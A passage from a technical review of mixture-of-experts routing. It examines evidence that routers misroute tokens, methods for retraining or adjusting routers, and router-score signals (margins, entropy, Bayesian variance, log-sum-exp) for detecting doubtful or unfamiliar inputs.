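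A standard result, Gibbs' inequality, makes the point general. If a model draws the next token $y$ from probabilities $p$, then any other set of probabilities $q$ has an expected loss at least as high as that of $p$ itself:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) \;\ge\; -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

The models in this study generated the solutions themselves, using their standard routes. When a model samples text from its own probabilities, no alternative route chosen without knowing the next token can have a lower average loss on that text than the standard route. An alternative could have a real advantage here for only two reasons. Keeping only correct solutions favours tokens that lead to right answers, and the sampling settings may have favoured likely tokens over unlikely ones. Yoon and colleagues partly concede this, writing that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the actual token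 was a fortunate sample.

Qwen3's standard route came first 0.8% of the time, below the 3% expected from picking one of the 33 routes at random, but this doesn't mean the router makes worse choices than chance. The alternatives are random variations on the router's own ranking, so the standard route probably lies near their centre and seldom gives an extreme result in either direction. It came sixth to tenth on 26% of fragile tokens, against 15% by chance, and its probability stayed close to the average of the alternatives, which fits this explanation. If the alternatives scattered around the standard route in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 32 would beat it by about 21 points on average, which matches the gap in Qwen3.

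"Uninformative" also describes some of these routers better than others. OLMoE's standard route ranked first about twice as often as chance would predict, and it gave the next token a probability of 57.3% on tokens where the alternatives averaged 50% or less. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's standard route ranked first less often than chance would predict in all three rows of the table.

*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026) described each expert by the 128 directions that best capture the hidden states the router sends to it, then measured how much of a new token's hidden state lay outside the directions of the experts on its route. Across three layers in each of six models, more lay outside when the route was replaced with other experts that had similar loads, by a median factor of 1.28. This shows that the routers are consistent, but it is only weak evidence that they are right.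 The directions come from the router's own past choices, so a router that always sent legal text to an unsuitable expert would still do well on this measure. The results are also averaged over all tokens, most of which are easy.

We need a second measurement to tell whether a route that looks better in hindsight is a real improvement. Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026) made one in *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, though their routes skip some layers and repeat others rather than choose experts. They call picking the best of many such routes in hindsight "a multiple-comparisons trap". On one set of puzzles, two thirds of the routes that a search had accepted as valid failed when the answer options were reordered.

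To correct for this, they sampled every route's answer twice, independently, and counted a route as better only if it was correct both times. At checkpoints from the first phase of training, luck accounted for 16 to 26 points of the apparent accuracy of the best routes chosen in hindsight. After later training, which makes models more confident and their answers less variable, it accounted for 4 to 10 points. After this correction, the best routes still scored 18 to 24 points above the standard order of layers in one family of models and 6 to 19 points above it in another.

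The same check would work for experts. One could choose the best route for a token using one correct continuation, then score that route on a second continuation that starts from the same text. In the example above, the route that favoured "So" would lose its advantage whenever the second continuation began with "Therefore".

Even when a better route exists, a router may be unable to identify it. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 methods for choosing among complete language models and found that many reach about the same accuracy, far below that of an ideal router, which picks a model that answers correctly whenever there is one. More training data, larger encoders and further encoder tuning added 1.24 points on average. The paper attributes the plateau to the router having to predict success before any model has attempted the question. A router inside a layer has the same limitation,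 since it scores the experts before any of them has run.

### Why training leaves a bad route in place

There is nevertheless a good reason to expect some real misrouting. An expert that doesn't run on a token learns nothing from it, and Yoon and colleagues show that much the same is true of the router's score for that expert. Raising the score of a selected expert $j$ increases its weight $g_j$ and shrinks the other weights in proportion, which moves the layer's output $h$ towards $E_j(x)$. The loss $C$ on the next token therefore changes at the rate

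$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j \, \nabla_h C \cdot \big(E_j(x) - h\big) & \text{if } j \in S \\ 0 & \text{if } j \notin S \end{cases}$$

where $\nabla_h C$ is the direction in which changing $h$ raises the loss fastest.

The four-expert layer from the first section selected A and B with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A returned (1, 0), B returned (0, 2), and the output was (0.73, 0.54). If a larger second component would improve the prediction, so that $\nabla_h C = (0, -1)$, the formula gives 0.39 for A and −0.39 for B, and training lowers A's score and raises B's. Expert C might have returned (0, 5), which would have helped far more, but its gradient is zero because the layer never computed its output. Training adjusts the balance between A and B and never compares either with C on this token.

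*Router Drift Control* (2026) derives the same formula and adds that an expert left out for one token may still receive gradients from others. This weakens the argument somewhat, because all tokens share the router's matrix. If the router selects C for a similar token, what the router learns from that token also affects how it scores C for this one. The signal is weakest for the kinds of token that C almost never processes.

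The formula assumes that the softmax covers only the selected scores. If it covers all the scores and the layer doesn't rescale the weights afterwards, an unselected score also affects the output, because it appears in the denominator of every weight. Its gradient is then no longer zero, but *VER* (2025), a paper on vision models for robots, points out that the update still doesn't involve the unselected expert's output. Training can therefore raise or lower C's score without any information about what C would have produced.

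Load balancing cannot show whether a different expert would have served a token better, because it uses only totals over many tokens. If two tokens swapped scores, and therefore routes, every total would stay the same, so balancing cannot distinguish a good assignment from its reverse. It does make neglected experts run more often, and some of those runs will happen to reveal a better choice, but it does not indicate which tokens would benefit.

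The omission is a choice made to save computation. *ProbMoE* (2026) describes DenseMixer, a method that sends gradients to all experts during training and leaves routing unchanged when the model is in use. This requires computing every expert's output for every token, and avoiding that computation in training is a large part of the reason for using a mixture of experts.

The gradient argument shows how a bad route can persist, but not how many routes are bad. It applies equally to tokens with confident routes and tokens with fragile ones.

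### Retraining the router alone

Yoon and colleagues then tested whether a router could learn to choose better. They froze every expert and every router except the last layer's, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, and trained on about 2,200 correct solutions per model. Wherever the next token had a probability below about 90%, they sampled alternative routes and picked the one with the lowest loss. If its loss was lower than the current route's, training raised the scores of experts used only in the better route and lowered those of experts used only in the current one.

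Yoon and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b with updated routers on 90 competition problems, with 160 attempts at each. This is a fairer test than the best-of-33 comparison, because the updated router must choose experts on new problems without knowing the next token. The measure was pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts is correct. The updated models did slightly better at most values of $K$, and the 95% intervals did not overlap over part of the range. Yoon and colleagues describe the gains as small and treat them as proof only that routing can recover some of the loss on hard tokens.

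Two features of the test weaken even this modest conclusion. The intervals reflect only chance variation among attempts at the same 90 problems, so they don't indicate how the gains would carry over to other problems. The only comparison is also with the original models. A router tuned on the same correct solutions with the ordinary prediction loss might have improved too, so the gains may not come from the search for better routes.

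The effect on the gap itself is more telling. The figures below cover fragile tokens and are percentages, with the gap in percentage points.

| | Original router, original solutions | Updated router, original solutions | Updated router, its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Selected route is best | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Probability under selected route | 37.5 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
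| Probability under best route | 56.6 | 56.8 | 59.5 |
| Gap | 19.2 | 21.9 | 20.5 |

Yoon and colleagues stress that the selected route now comes first more often and that fewer tokens are fragile. But training the router specifically to close the gap did not narrow it. On the original solutions, the gap grew, and the selected route gave the actual next token a lower probability than before. Comparisons across the columns are rough because the set of fragile tokens changes with the router. Perhaps a single linear layer cannot learn the right choices from 2,200 solutions. We would also expect this result if most of the gap were hindsight, because any router would then have little to learn.

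An earlier study, *C3PO* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025), recovered much more. It adjusted the routing weights of OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE separately for each test question. The study's upper bound used the correct answer to find the best weights. Its practical method worked without using the correct answer, by finding similar questions that the model had already answered correctly and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on those. The figures are average accuracies over six benchmarks.

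| | Default routing | Adjusted without the answer | Adjusted with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 69.9% | 79.2% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeekMoE | 66.4% | 74.4% | 80.8% |

Li and colleagues say the practical method reaches about 93% of the upper bound's accuracy. By the same measure, OLMoE's default routing already reaches 82%. The method closes 61% of the gap between default routing and the upper bound for OLMoE, and 56% for DeepSeekMoE.

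These large gains are the best evidence here that default routes can be wrong in a way that can be corrected in advance. Some of the improvement comes from having similar solved questions at hand. Putting such questions into OLMoE's prompt, without changing its routing, raised accuracy to 73.7%, which is 5.5 points lower than with the routing changes. The method changes both which experts run and how much weight each one gets. About 71% of the experts in the final top eight were already there before the adjustment, so on average it replaced two or three of the eight.

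### Confident mistakes and the same problem as an image

The token-level study doesn't test Mars's claim about confident mistakes, because it uses solutions with correct final answers, which will contain almost no such mistakes apart from slips that the model later corrected. It also draws its alternative routes only from the 32 experts that the router ranks highest, a quarter of the layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and a confidently mistaken router may rank the suitable expert much lower. Researchers could test his claim by taking wrong solutions, finding the first false step in each and checking whether another route would have made the correct step more likely.

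Xu and colleagues came closer to this by studying errors on problems that the model could solve. They rendered the text of 500 problems from the MATH dataset as images, one per problem. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a version of Qwen3 that also accepts images, answered 92.8% correctly as text. It answered 89.0% correctly when the images used a printed typeface, 88.2% with a handwriting typeface and 87.4% with handwriting on a grid.

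Misreading accounts for only part of the drop. A language model classified the problems that Qwen3-VL solved as text but failed as images, and attributed 68% to 73% of the failures to faulty reasoning after a correct reading. These percentages are based on 22 to 29 failures for each version. One example, from a related set of picture problems, asks when a 4-foot beanstalk that doubles in height every day will pass a window 20 feet up. The model read all the numbers correctly but counted the starting height as day 1, so it answered four days instead of three. The answer was fluent and orderly, much as Mars would predict, although the problem's format triggered the error, not a shared vocabulary.

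Xu and colleagues suspected that images lead the router away from the experts needed for reasoning. To find those experts, they compared how often the router selects each expert on two kinds of text:

$$\Delta_i = (\text{share of maths tokens sent to } i) - (\text{share of general tokens sent to } i)$$

An expert counted as a mathematics expert if $\Delta_i$ exceeded 0.3, a demanding threshold in a model where the average expert receives 6.25% of tokens. Most of these experts were in the middle layers. Image experts, identified by a similar comparison with a threshold of 0.2, were mainly in the early and final layers. The middle-layer routes for image and text versions of a problem also differed more for the versions with lower accuracy, but this correlation is weak evidence because there were only three versions.

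In the stronger test, Xu and colleagues intervened while the model worked on an image, raising the router score of each mathematics expert by half the standard deviation of the scores in its layer. This made the router more likely to select those experts without forcing it to. Accuracy on the handwritten version rose from 88.2% to 89.4%, which recovers about a quarter of the loss relative to text. Raising the scores of the same number of randomly chosen experts lowered accuracy to 85.2%. Across six benchmarks and three models, including Kimi-VL and Llama 4 Scout, the average gain per model was between 1.2 and 2.4 points. Some individual gains are tiny, such as Qwen3-VL's improvement of 2.15 points in chemistry, which amounts to two questions out of 93.

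The random control is less informative than it looks. A mathematics expert is defined as one that the router already selects for more than 30% of mathematical tokens, so raising its score often changes nothing. The router would usually have left out a random expert, and forcing it in displaces an expert that scored higher. A fairer control would raise the scores of experts that run just as often but are not specific to mathematics.

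Another comparison partly addresses this. On MathVerse, a benchmark of geometry and function graphs, Xu and colleagues identified the experts to boost from either text versions of the same problems or primary-school arithmetic. Boosting the experts matched to the problems raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 1.9 points, while boosting the arithmetic experts raised it by 0.25. For Llama 4 Scout, the matched experts raised accuracy by 1.0 point and the arithmetic experts lowered it by 1.0. So it matters which experts are boosted, and "mathematics" is again too broad a domain. Kimi-VL is an exception, since it gained 1.9 points even from the arithmetic experts, compared with 3.2 from the matched ones.

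Whether the image caused the misrouting remains open. The intervention remained active while the model wrote out its reasoning, which is text whether the problem is given as an image or as text, so it might improve mathematical reasoning in either format. Raising the same experts' scores on the text versions would settle this. If text accuracy rose just as much, the original routes would have been imperfect for both formats, and the image would not be the cause. Xu and colleagues do not report such a test, and they acknowledge that establishing causality would take more controlled interventions.

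Labels from pairs of this kind avoid the hindsight problem, because the text version shows what the model can do without anyone searching through routes for the best result. The same design works with any change that should not affect the answer, such as paraphrasing the problem or rounding the model's weights to fewer bits. A pair shows that the model failed on a problem it could solve, but the cause may lie outside the router. Even if the router is at fault, the pair doesn't show which of many thousands of routing decisions was wrong.

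## Measuring how close an input lies to a boundary between experts

A monitor can calculate several signs of a doubtful route directly from the router's scores. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest as $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots$, the router margin introduced earlier is

$$m = s_{(k)} - s_{(k+1)}$$

A small margin means that a slight change in the scores would replace an expert. Router entropy measures how widely the router spreads its probabilities. If $p_i$ is the softmax over all $N$ scores, the entropy is

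$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy of the router's weights is zero when one expert has all the weight and $\ln N$ when all $N$ experts have equal weight. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. The quantity $1 - \max_i p_i$ is the share of the weight that goes to all experts except the highest-weighted one.

Of these formulas, only the one for the margin contains $k$, the number of experts that run. Two tokens in a layer that selects two of four experts illustrate the difference.

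| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Router scores | 3.0, 1.0, 0.9, −1.0 | 1.0, 0.9, −1.0, −1.1 |
| Router margin | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Router entropy (nats) | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| One minus the largest weight | 0.22 | 0.54 |

The margin marks token 1 as the doubtful case, while the other two measures mark token 2. For token 1, a change of just over 0.1 in one score would replace the second expert, although that expert has only 12% of the weight after the layer rescales the selected pair's weights. For token 2, the top two scores are nearly equal, but both experts run anyway, so their order doesn't affect the selection. The entropy is high because these two experts split the weight evenly, even though the selection of both is secure. Similarly, in a layer that selects eight experts, the entropy is 2.08 nats if each has an eighth of the weight, however far behind the other experts are.

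Entropy can also mislead when only one expert runs. *GEMINUS* (Wan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a self-driving system whose experts are complete driving policies. Five specialists handle merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs, and a sixth, the global expert, is trained on all the data. The router is trained on labelled scenes and normally picks the highest-scoring specialist. If the entropy divided by $\ln N$ reaches a set threshold, the system uses the global expert instead.

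Normalised entropy doesn't measure distance to a boundary, though it may suit Wan and colleagues' aim of catching scenes that are ambiguous in general. If two of the five specialists tie at 50% each, the entropy is 0.43. If one specialist has 60% and the other four have 10% each, it is 0.76, even though the first is six times as probable as any other. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore activate the global expert in the second case but not for the tie. One minus the largest weight ranks the two cases correctly, at 0.5 for the tie and 0.4 for the second case.

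### The geometry of boundaries

Under a linear router, experts $i$ and $j$ tie wherever

$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot x + b_i - b_j = 0$$

where $w_i$ is the row of the router's matrix that belongs to expert $i$. This equation describes a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat sheet in a space of many dimensions. The distance from a hidden state $x$ to that sheet is

$$d_{ij}(x) = \frac{|s_i - s_j|}{\|w_i - w_j\|}$$

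A route stays the same as long as every selected expert outscores every unselected one. The inputs that share a route therefore form a region with at most $k(N-k)$ flat sides, or 960 in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. An input's distance to the nearest change of route is the smallest $d_{ij}$ over all pairs of a selected and an unselected expert.

The nearest boundary may not be between the two experts that set the router margin. If expert B leads C by 0.1 and their router weight rows are 0.1 apart, the hidden state must move by 1 before they swap places. If A leads D by 0.5 and their rows are 5 apart, a move of 0.1 is enough. Raw margins are also hard to compare between layers, because one layer's rows may be much longer than another's. Dividing each margin by the distance between the two experts' rows corrects for this.

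Moving the hidden state along the directions that Ye and colleagues called blind doesn't change any margin, so it doesn't bring the state closer to any boundary.

Rastegar (2026), in *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models*, studies how many inputs lie close to a boundary when only the top expert runs. The margin $\Delta$ is then the highest score minus the second highest, and the probability that it is at most $w$ is called the boundary mass. The work's main concern is how far a "soft" router, which blends all the experts, differs from a "hard" one, which runs only the winner. The experts other than the winner have a combined weight of at most

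$$(K-1)\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

where $K$ is the number of experts and $\tau$ is the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. With four experts, a temperature of 1 and a margin of 5, the losers share at most 2% of the weight. At a margin of 0.1 the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. Soft and hard routing can therefore differ substantially only near boundaries, and the boundary mass determines how much this matters overall.

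For a thin band around a smooth boundary, the share of inputs inside it grows in proportion to the band's width. If the gap between two experts' scores is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, about 4% of inputs have a margin of at most 0.1, and about 8% have a margin of at most 0.2. Rastegar also distinguishes ties for first place from ties between any two experts, since a tie between two lower-scoring experts doesn't affect the choice. When several experts run, only ties between a selected and an unselected expert can change the route.

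Small margins become more common as the number of experts grows. If four scores are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the second and third highest differ by 0.59 standard deviations on average. With 128 scores, the eighth and ninth highest differ by about 0.06. Real router scores aren't independent, but they probably also get closer together as experts are added. A threshold that flags few tokens in a layer with few experts could therefore flag almost every token in a layer with many, so flagging the lowest few percent of margins in each layer would work better.

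### How easily noise changes a route

In the master's thesis *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, Li (2025) measured how noise affects routing. The model, IBM's Granite-3.1 3B, selects 8 of 40 experts in each of 32 layers. Li fine-tuned it on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about elementary science, then added random noise to the token vectors before a layer. Li compared the routes with and without noise using Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both routes divided by the number in either. Replacing one of the eight experts gives a similarity of 0.78, and replacing two gives 0.60.

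The routes were least stable in the first two layers, the last four, and two groups of layers in between. In the layers that Li selected as most fragile, the average similarity was 0.650, so the noise typically replaced one or two experts out of eight.

Li describes the noise as minimal and meaningless, and concludes that standard routing is brittle. But in the main layer-by-layer analysis, the noise added to *each component* had a standard deviation of 1% of the average vector's length. A Granite hidden state has 1,536 components, so the whole displacement is about 39% of the vector's length ($0.01 \times \sqrt{1536} \approx 0.39$). The displacement towards any particular boundary is only about 1% of the vector's length, but the hidden state might cross the boundary between any of 256 pairs of a selected and an unselected expert. The result confirms that hidden states often lie near some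 boundary. It is weaker evidence that trivial disturbances change routes, because a displacement this large might well change what the hidden state represents.

### Routers that are uncertain about their scores

The margin is computed as if each score were exact, but a Bayesian router uses a range of plausible values for each score. If the gap between experts B and C has a standard deviation of 0.5, a measured margin of 0.1 in B's favor leaves a 42% chance that C's true score is higher. With a margin of 1.9, the chance is below 0.01%.

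The simplest version that Li tried uses dropout, which randomly sets some components of the hidden state to zero. The router calculates its scores 35 times, each time with a different random 5% of the components dropped. It then averages the 35 sets of probabilities and selects the top eight experts. The uncertainty signal is the variance of each expert's score across the 35 runs, summed over all the experts.

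For a linear router, one can calculate the expected value of this signal without any sampling. If dropout removes a fraction $q$ of the components and scales up the rest to compensate,

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(s_i) = \frac{q}{1-q}\sum_d x_d^2 \sum_i W_{id}^2$$

where $d$ runs over the components of the hidden state. The differences between scores don't appear in this formula, so the variance contains no measure of distance to a boundary. It is a weighted version of the hidden state's squared length. Li's router has no bias term, so doubling the hidden state doubles every gap between scores and quadruples the variance. The margin would then indicate a safer route while the variance indicated more doubt. If the model fixes the vector's length before routing, the variance depends on how that length is spread over the components.

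A variational router learns its uncertainty. Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, develop this approach from the thesis. A small extra network reads the hidden state and produces a correction $\Delta\mu(x)$ to the scores and a matrix $L(x)$ that controls their spread. Each sample of the scores is

$$s = Wx + \Delta\mu(x) + L(x)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a vector of fresh random numbers from a standard bell curve. Training minimises the usual prediction loss plus a penalty that pulls the correction towards zero and the variance of each score towards 1. The network therefore learns to reduce the variance where random scores would harm its predictions. In use, the router again averages the probabilities from 35 samples before it selects the experts.

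The signal is again the sum of the variances. Li and Wicker argue that this sum captures correlations between similar experts, but it includes only the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix $\Sigma = LL^\top$, and correlations are in the other entries. They matter for the boundary because

$$\mathrm{Var}(s_i - s_j) = \Sigma_{ii} + \Sigma_{jj} - 2\Sigma_{ij}$$

Suppose two experts' scores each have a variance of 1. If the scores always rise and fall together by the same amount, the gap between them has a variance of 0. If they always move by the same amount in opposite directions, the gap has a variance of 4. The sum of the scores' variances is 2 in both cases, so this signal can't distinguish them. It leaves out information that the router has and that is needed to estimate the chance that its route would change.

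Another version predicts a temperature for each input, divides the scores by it and samples the experts from the resulting probabilities. An ambiguous input should get a high temperature, which makes its routing more random, but training tended to make the temperature uninformative, even when the objective included a term that rewarded higher temperatures.

These routers add little computation, about 1.1% for the variational router with a full covariance matrix and 2.3% for dropout. They also reduced overconfidence. On OpenBookQA, the full variational router cut the average gap between Granite's confidence and its accuracy from 25.2 percentage points to 1.5, while accuracy barely changed, from 74.6% to 74.0%. On medical questions, however, the same router's accuracy was 49.4%, compared with 55.0% for the standard one, although Li and Wicker say the gains come without a loss of accuracy.

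Routes became more stable too. In Granite's fragile layers, the full variational router raised route similarity under noise from 0.650 to 0.897, the 38% improvement Li and Wicker report in their summary. On a Qwen model, similarity rose less at the highest noise level they list, from 0.532 to 0.612. Drawing experts at random, with no further training, raised Granite's similarity to 0.722, which is puzzling because independent random draws should make two routes less alike. The comparison may have used the same draws for both routes.

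### Recognising unfamiliar questions

Li then tested whether the signals could detect questions unlike those used for fine-tuning. The model was fine-tuned only on OpenBookQA, and Li measured how well each signal separated new OpenBookQA questions from questions in another dataset. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge contain school science questions, which are fairly similar to those in OpenBookQA. MedMCQA contains questions from medical entrance exams, and the law questions come from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The table shows AUROC for Granite.

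| Signal | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router entropy, standard router | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.683 |
| Score variance, dropout router | 0.610 | 0.677 | 0.786 | 0.793 |
| Score variance, full variational router | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.844 | 0.834 |
| Predicted temperature | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.512 | 0.523 |
| Output entropy, standard router | 0.611 | 0.687 | 0.762 | 0.783 |
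| Output entropy, dropout router | 0.611 | 0.697 | 0.793 | 0.802 |
| Output entropy, full variational router | 0.613 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.843 |

Output entropy measures how spread out the model's final probabilities are over its vocabulary. It indicates doubt about the answer and can be computed without access to the router.

Score variance clearly beat router entropy on medicine and law. The improvements from 0.679 to 0.786 and 0.844 are far larger than the shift of about 0.015 that chance would typically cause with 500 questions from each dataset. On ARC-Easy, none of the signals did much better than the others. Making the router Bayesian did little to improve router entropy as a signal, which reached only 0.684 on medicine with dropout and 0.692 with the full variational router.

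The thesis's results contradict Li's conclusion that the router's internal signals decisively outperform output entropy. Score variance from the dropout router did better than the standard model's output entropy on medicine and law, and slightly worse on the school questions. When both signals came from the same model, output entropy did at least as well as score variance in every test, including those of a simpler variational router that gives each expert an independent variance. Most of the differences are small enough to be chance, but they give no reason to prefer the router's signal for spotting unfamiliar questions. Changing the router did make output entropy better at spotting them.

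That improvement depended on which layers Li changed. Using dropout in ten fragile layers raised the output entropy's AUROC on medicine from 0.762 to 0.793, but using it in the last layer alone left it at 0.762.

The 2026 paper mostly repeats the thesis's figures for Granite, so it does not independently confirm them. One figure differs considerably, as router entropy for the router with a learned temperature reached 0.683 on medicine in the thesis and 0.834 in the paper. Li and Wicker calculate entropy after dividing the scores by the temperature, and they credit the gain to the interaction between the two. But the predicted temperature alone was almost useless, and a different fixed temperature might produce a similar gain. In the driving example, the tie had a normalised entropy of 0.43 and the clear winner 0.76. At a temperature of 0.3, the tie stays at 0.43 while the clear winner falls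 to 0.04, so the tie now has the higher entropy. Calculating the standard router's entropy at several fixed temperatures would show whether the learned temperature contributes anything.

None of these tests measures misrouting, because the labels record only which dataset a question came from. The router may have chosen well for many of the medical questions and badly for some of the familiar ones. A signal could also succeed by responding to a question's length or style. Training did not directly teach the variational network to be uncertain about unfamiliar questions, because the training data contained none. Its higher variance on medicine and law is a by-product of how it generalises and might not carry over to other kinds of unfamiliar text.

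### Mars's penalty for confidence at boundaries

Mars proposes adding a penalty to the router's training so that its entropy becomes a better warning of misrouting. The penalty would apply when an input is equally far from several experts but the router's output still has low entropy. Whether the penalty would have any effect depends on how one measures distance.

If the router's score is the measure of distance, with a higher score meaning a shorter distance, then experts at equal distances have equal scores, and the softmax already gives them equal weights. Raising the penalty would not make those weights any more equal.

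Another option is to treat each row of the router's matrix as the centre of an expert's territory. Li describes the rows as centroids in this sense. The squared distance from a hidden state to a row is

$$\|x - w_i\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\,w_i \cdot x + \|w_i\|^2$$

If all the rows have the same length and the router has no bias, equal distances again mean equal scores. If the lengths differ, equal distances can give different scores. Suppose two experts have rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the hidden state is (1, 0.5), which is equally far from both. The scores are 2 and 0.5, and a softmax over the two gives the first expert 82% of the weight. The penalty would push the router towards an equal split. But the rows only show how the router chooses, so equal distance from them is not evidence that the experts would process the token equally well.

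The penalty therefore needs a distance that doesn't come from the router. One could measure how far the input lies from the tokens each expert processed in training, or run several experts on the input and compare their losses. The driving system's labelled scenes are another independent source. With any of these, the router would learn to approximate the external measure. This could be useful if the measure is too slow to calculate for every token, but the router's entropy would be no better a warning than the measure it learned from.

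The word "equidistant" also covers two situations. An input can be equally close to two suitable experts, in which case either will do, or equally far from every expert, in which case none may be suitable. The penalty would raise the entropy in both cases, making them harder to tell apart.

The learned-temperature router's training objective rewarded randomness on every input, and Li attributes the uninformative temperatures to the prediction loss outweighing that reward. Mars's penalty is more selective, but it would also compete with the prediction loss whenever a confident route predicts the next token better. A weak penalty might have no effect, and a strong one could make good routes worse.

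### Boundaries that move during training

Boundaries shift every time training changes the model's weights. For a small update, the gap between experts $i$ and $j$ on a given token changes by approximately

$$\Delta(s_i - s_j) \approx (\Delta w_i - \Delta w_j)\cdot x + (w_i - w_j)\cdot \Delta x$$

if the router's biases stay fixed. The first term comes from changes to the router and the second from changes to earlier layers, which alter the hidden state that reaches it. The route changes when the shift is large enough to reverse the order of a selected and an unselected expert. Freezing the router removes only the first term, so a token's route can change even when the boundary itself stays in place.

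Li and Wicker cite earlier work that found such drift during fine-tuning and linked it to worse performance. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific measurement for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. After one update, roughly 10% of the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base activated for the same response had changed. Each route in that model has eight experts, so an average of about 0.8 experts per route changed. If each changed route had lost only one expert, about four in five routes would have changed.

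These changes disrupted training because the method compares the probabilities that the old and new versions of the model give to the same text. When different experts run, the comparison mixes the effect of the update with the effect of the new route. With an earlier training algorithm, Zheng and colleagues had to make the new version reuse the old version's routes for training to converge properly. Their finding is consistent with many of the model's margins being small, but it doesn't show that either set of routes was better.

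A monitoring threshold set on one version of a model may therefore not suit the next. Anyone who fine-tunes a model would need to measure its margins again, even if they left the routers unchanged.

Boundaries that move during training could also make misrouting less harmful for the inputs near them. As a boundary shifts, tokens close to it go sometimes to one expert and sometimes to the other, so both learn from them. The random noise in Chen and colleagues' training set-up has the same effect. With only two experts, the one whose score is 0.1 lower would still receive the input about 40% of the time. Experts that have both trained on such inputs may produce similar outputs for them, so it may matter little which one runs. Whether a small margin predicts a worse answer therefore has to be measured.

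### Confident mistakes far from any boundary

An input deep inside one expert's region gives that expert a high score, whether or not the expert has learned to handle it. If the router has no bias and a hidden state moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, every gap between scores grows in proportion to the distance. An expert that leads its only rival by 1 has 73% of the weight. Three times as far out, it leads by 3 and has 95%. The margin rises and the entropy falls, even far beyond the training data. Normalizing the hidden state to a fixed length limits this effect, but an unfamiliar combination of features can still give one expert a high score.

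Mars's question about the fishing net could also lie far from any boundary if earlier layers have already given "net" its computing sense. Lowering the alarm threshold enough to catch the question would then flag much of the computing text that the router handles correctly.

Score variance could do better, because it can depend on directions in the hidden state that don't affect the scores. A variational router's extra network reads the whole hidden state, including those directions, and the dropout formula generally gives them some weight too. Both signals might therefore respond to an unfamiliar feature that leaves the margin unchanged, which could help explain why they did better than router entropy on medicine and law. In the fishing net example, if earlier layers have removed every trace of the fishing sense from the hidden state, no signal calculated from that state can recover it.

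## Detecting inputs that no expert fits

A router has to choose experts even when none of them suits the input, and its weights look the same either way. For example, if a layer selects two of four experts and every expert scores 8 lower for token 2 than for token 1, the router still gives both tokens the same weights.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Router scores | 2, 1, 0, −1 | −6, −7, −8, −9 |
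| Softmax over all four | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 |
| Weights of the selected pair | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Router margin | 1 | 1 |
| Router entropy (nats) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Log-sum-exp of the scores | 2.44 | −5.56 |

A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so no measure calculated from its weights can distinguish these tokens. If token 2's low scores mean that no expert fits it, a monitor can detect this only from the scores before the softmax.

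The log-sum-exp in the last row uses those scores:

$$\mathrm{LSE}(s) = \ln \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_i}$$

It is always slightly above the highest score. In out-of-distribution detection, the study of how to recognise inputs unlike the training data, its negative is known as the energy score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) writes the largest softmax weight in terms of it:

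$$\ln \max_i p_i = s_{(1)} - \mathrm{LSE}(s)$$

The right-hand side is −0.44 for both tokens, which gives a weight of 0.64. The two tokens differ only in the overall level of their scores, and the subtraction removes that level.

### What sets the level of the scores

A low log-sum-exp would be a convenient alarm if training lowered the scores of inputs that no expert fits. The prediction loss of a softmax router gives it no reason to. Adding up the gradients for the selected experts' scores, in the form given earlier, yields

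$$\sum_{j \in S} \frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \nabla_h C \cdot \Big(\sum_{j \in S} g_j E_j(x) - h\Big) = 0$$

because the weighted sum of the outputs is $h$ itself. Training can raise one score relative to another, but it doesn't push all of them up or down together. Under plain gradient descent, the average of the rows of $W$ therefore keeps its random starting value, and a token's average score depends on how its hidden state happens to line up with that random vector. Practical training methods do change the average, but nothing in the prediction loss ties it to how well the experts fit.

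The log-sum-exp equals the average score plus the log-sum-exp of the deviations from that average. For token 1 this is 0.5 + 1.94, and for token 2 it is −7.5 + 1.94. The prediction loss affects only the second term, which is the same for both tokens.

The log-sum-exp may still work despite this. Image classifiers also pass their scores through a softmax, whose output doesn't change when the same constant is added to every score, and the log-sum-exp still detects unfamiliar images fairly well. But a threshold on the raw value needs to be checked for each model. *TriScore* (2026) describes how some classes cause errors in classifiers because their scores are persistently high for reasons unrelated to the input. The remedy is to subtract each class's average score on familiar data before taking the log-sum-exp. A router monitor could do the same for each expert. Subtracting each token's own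 average instead would erase the difference between tokens 1 and 2.

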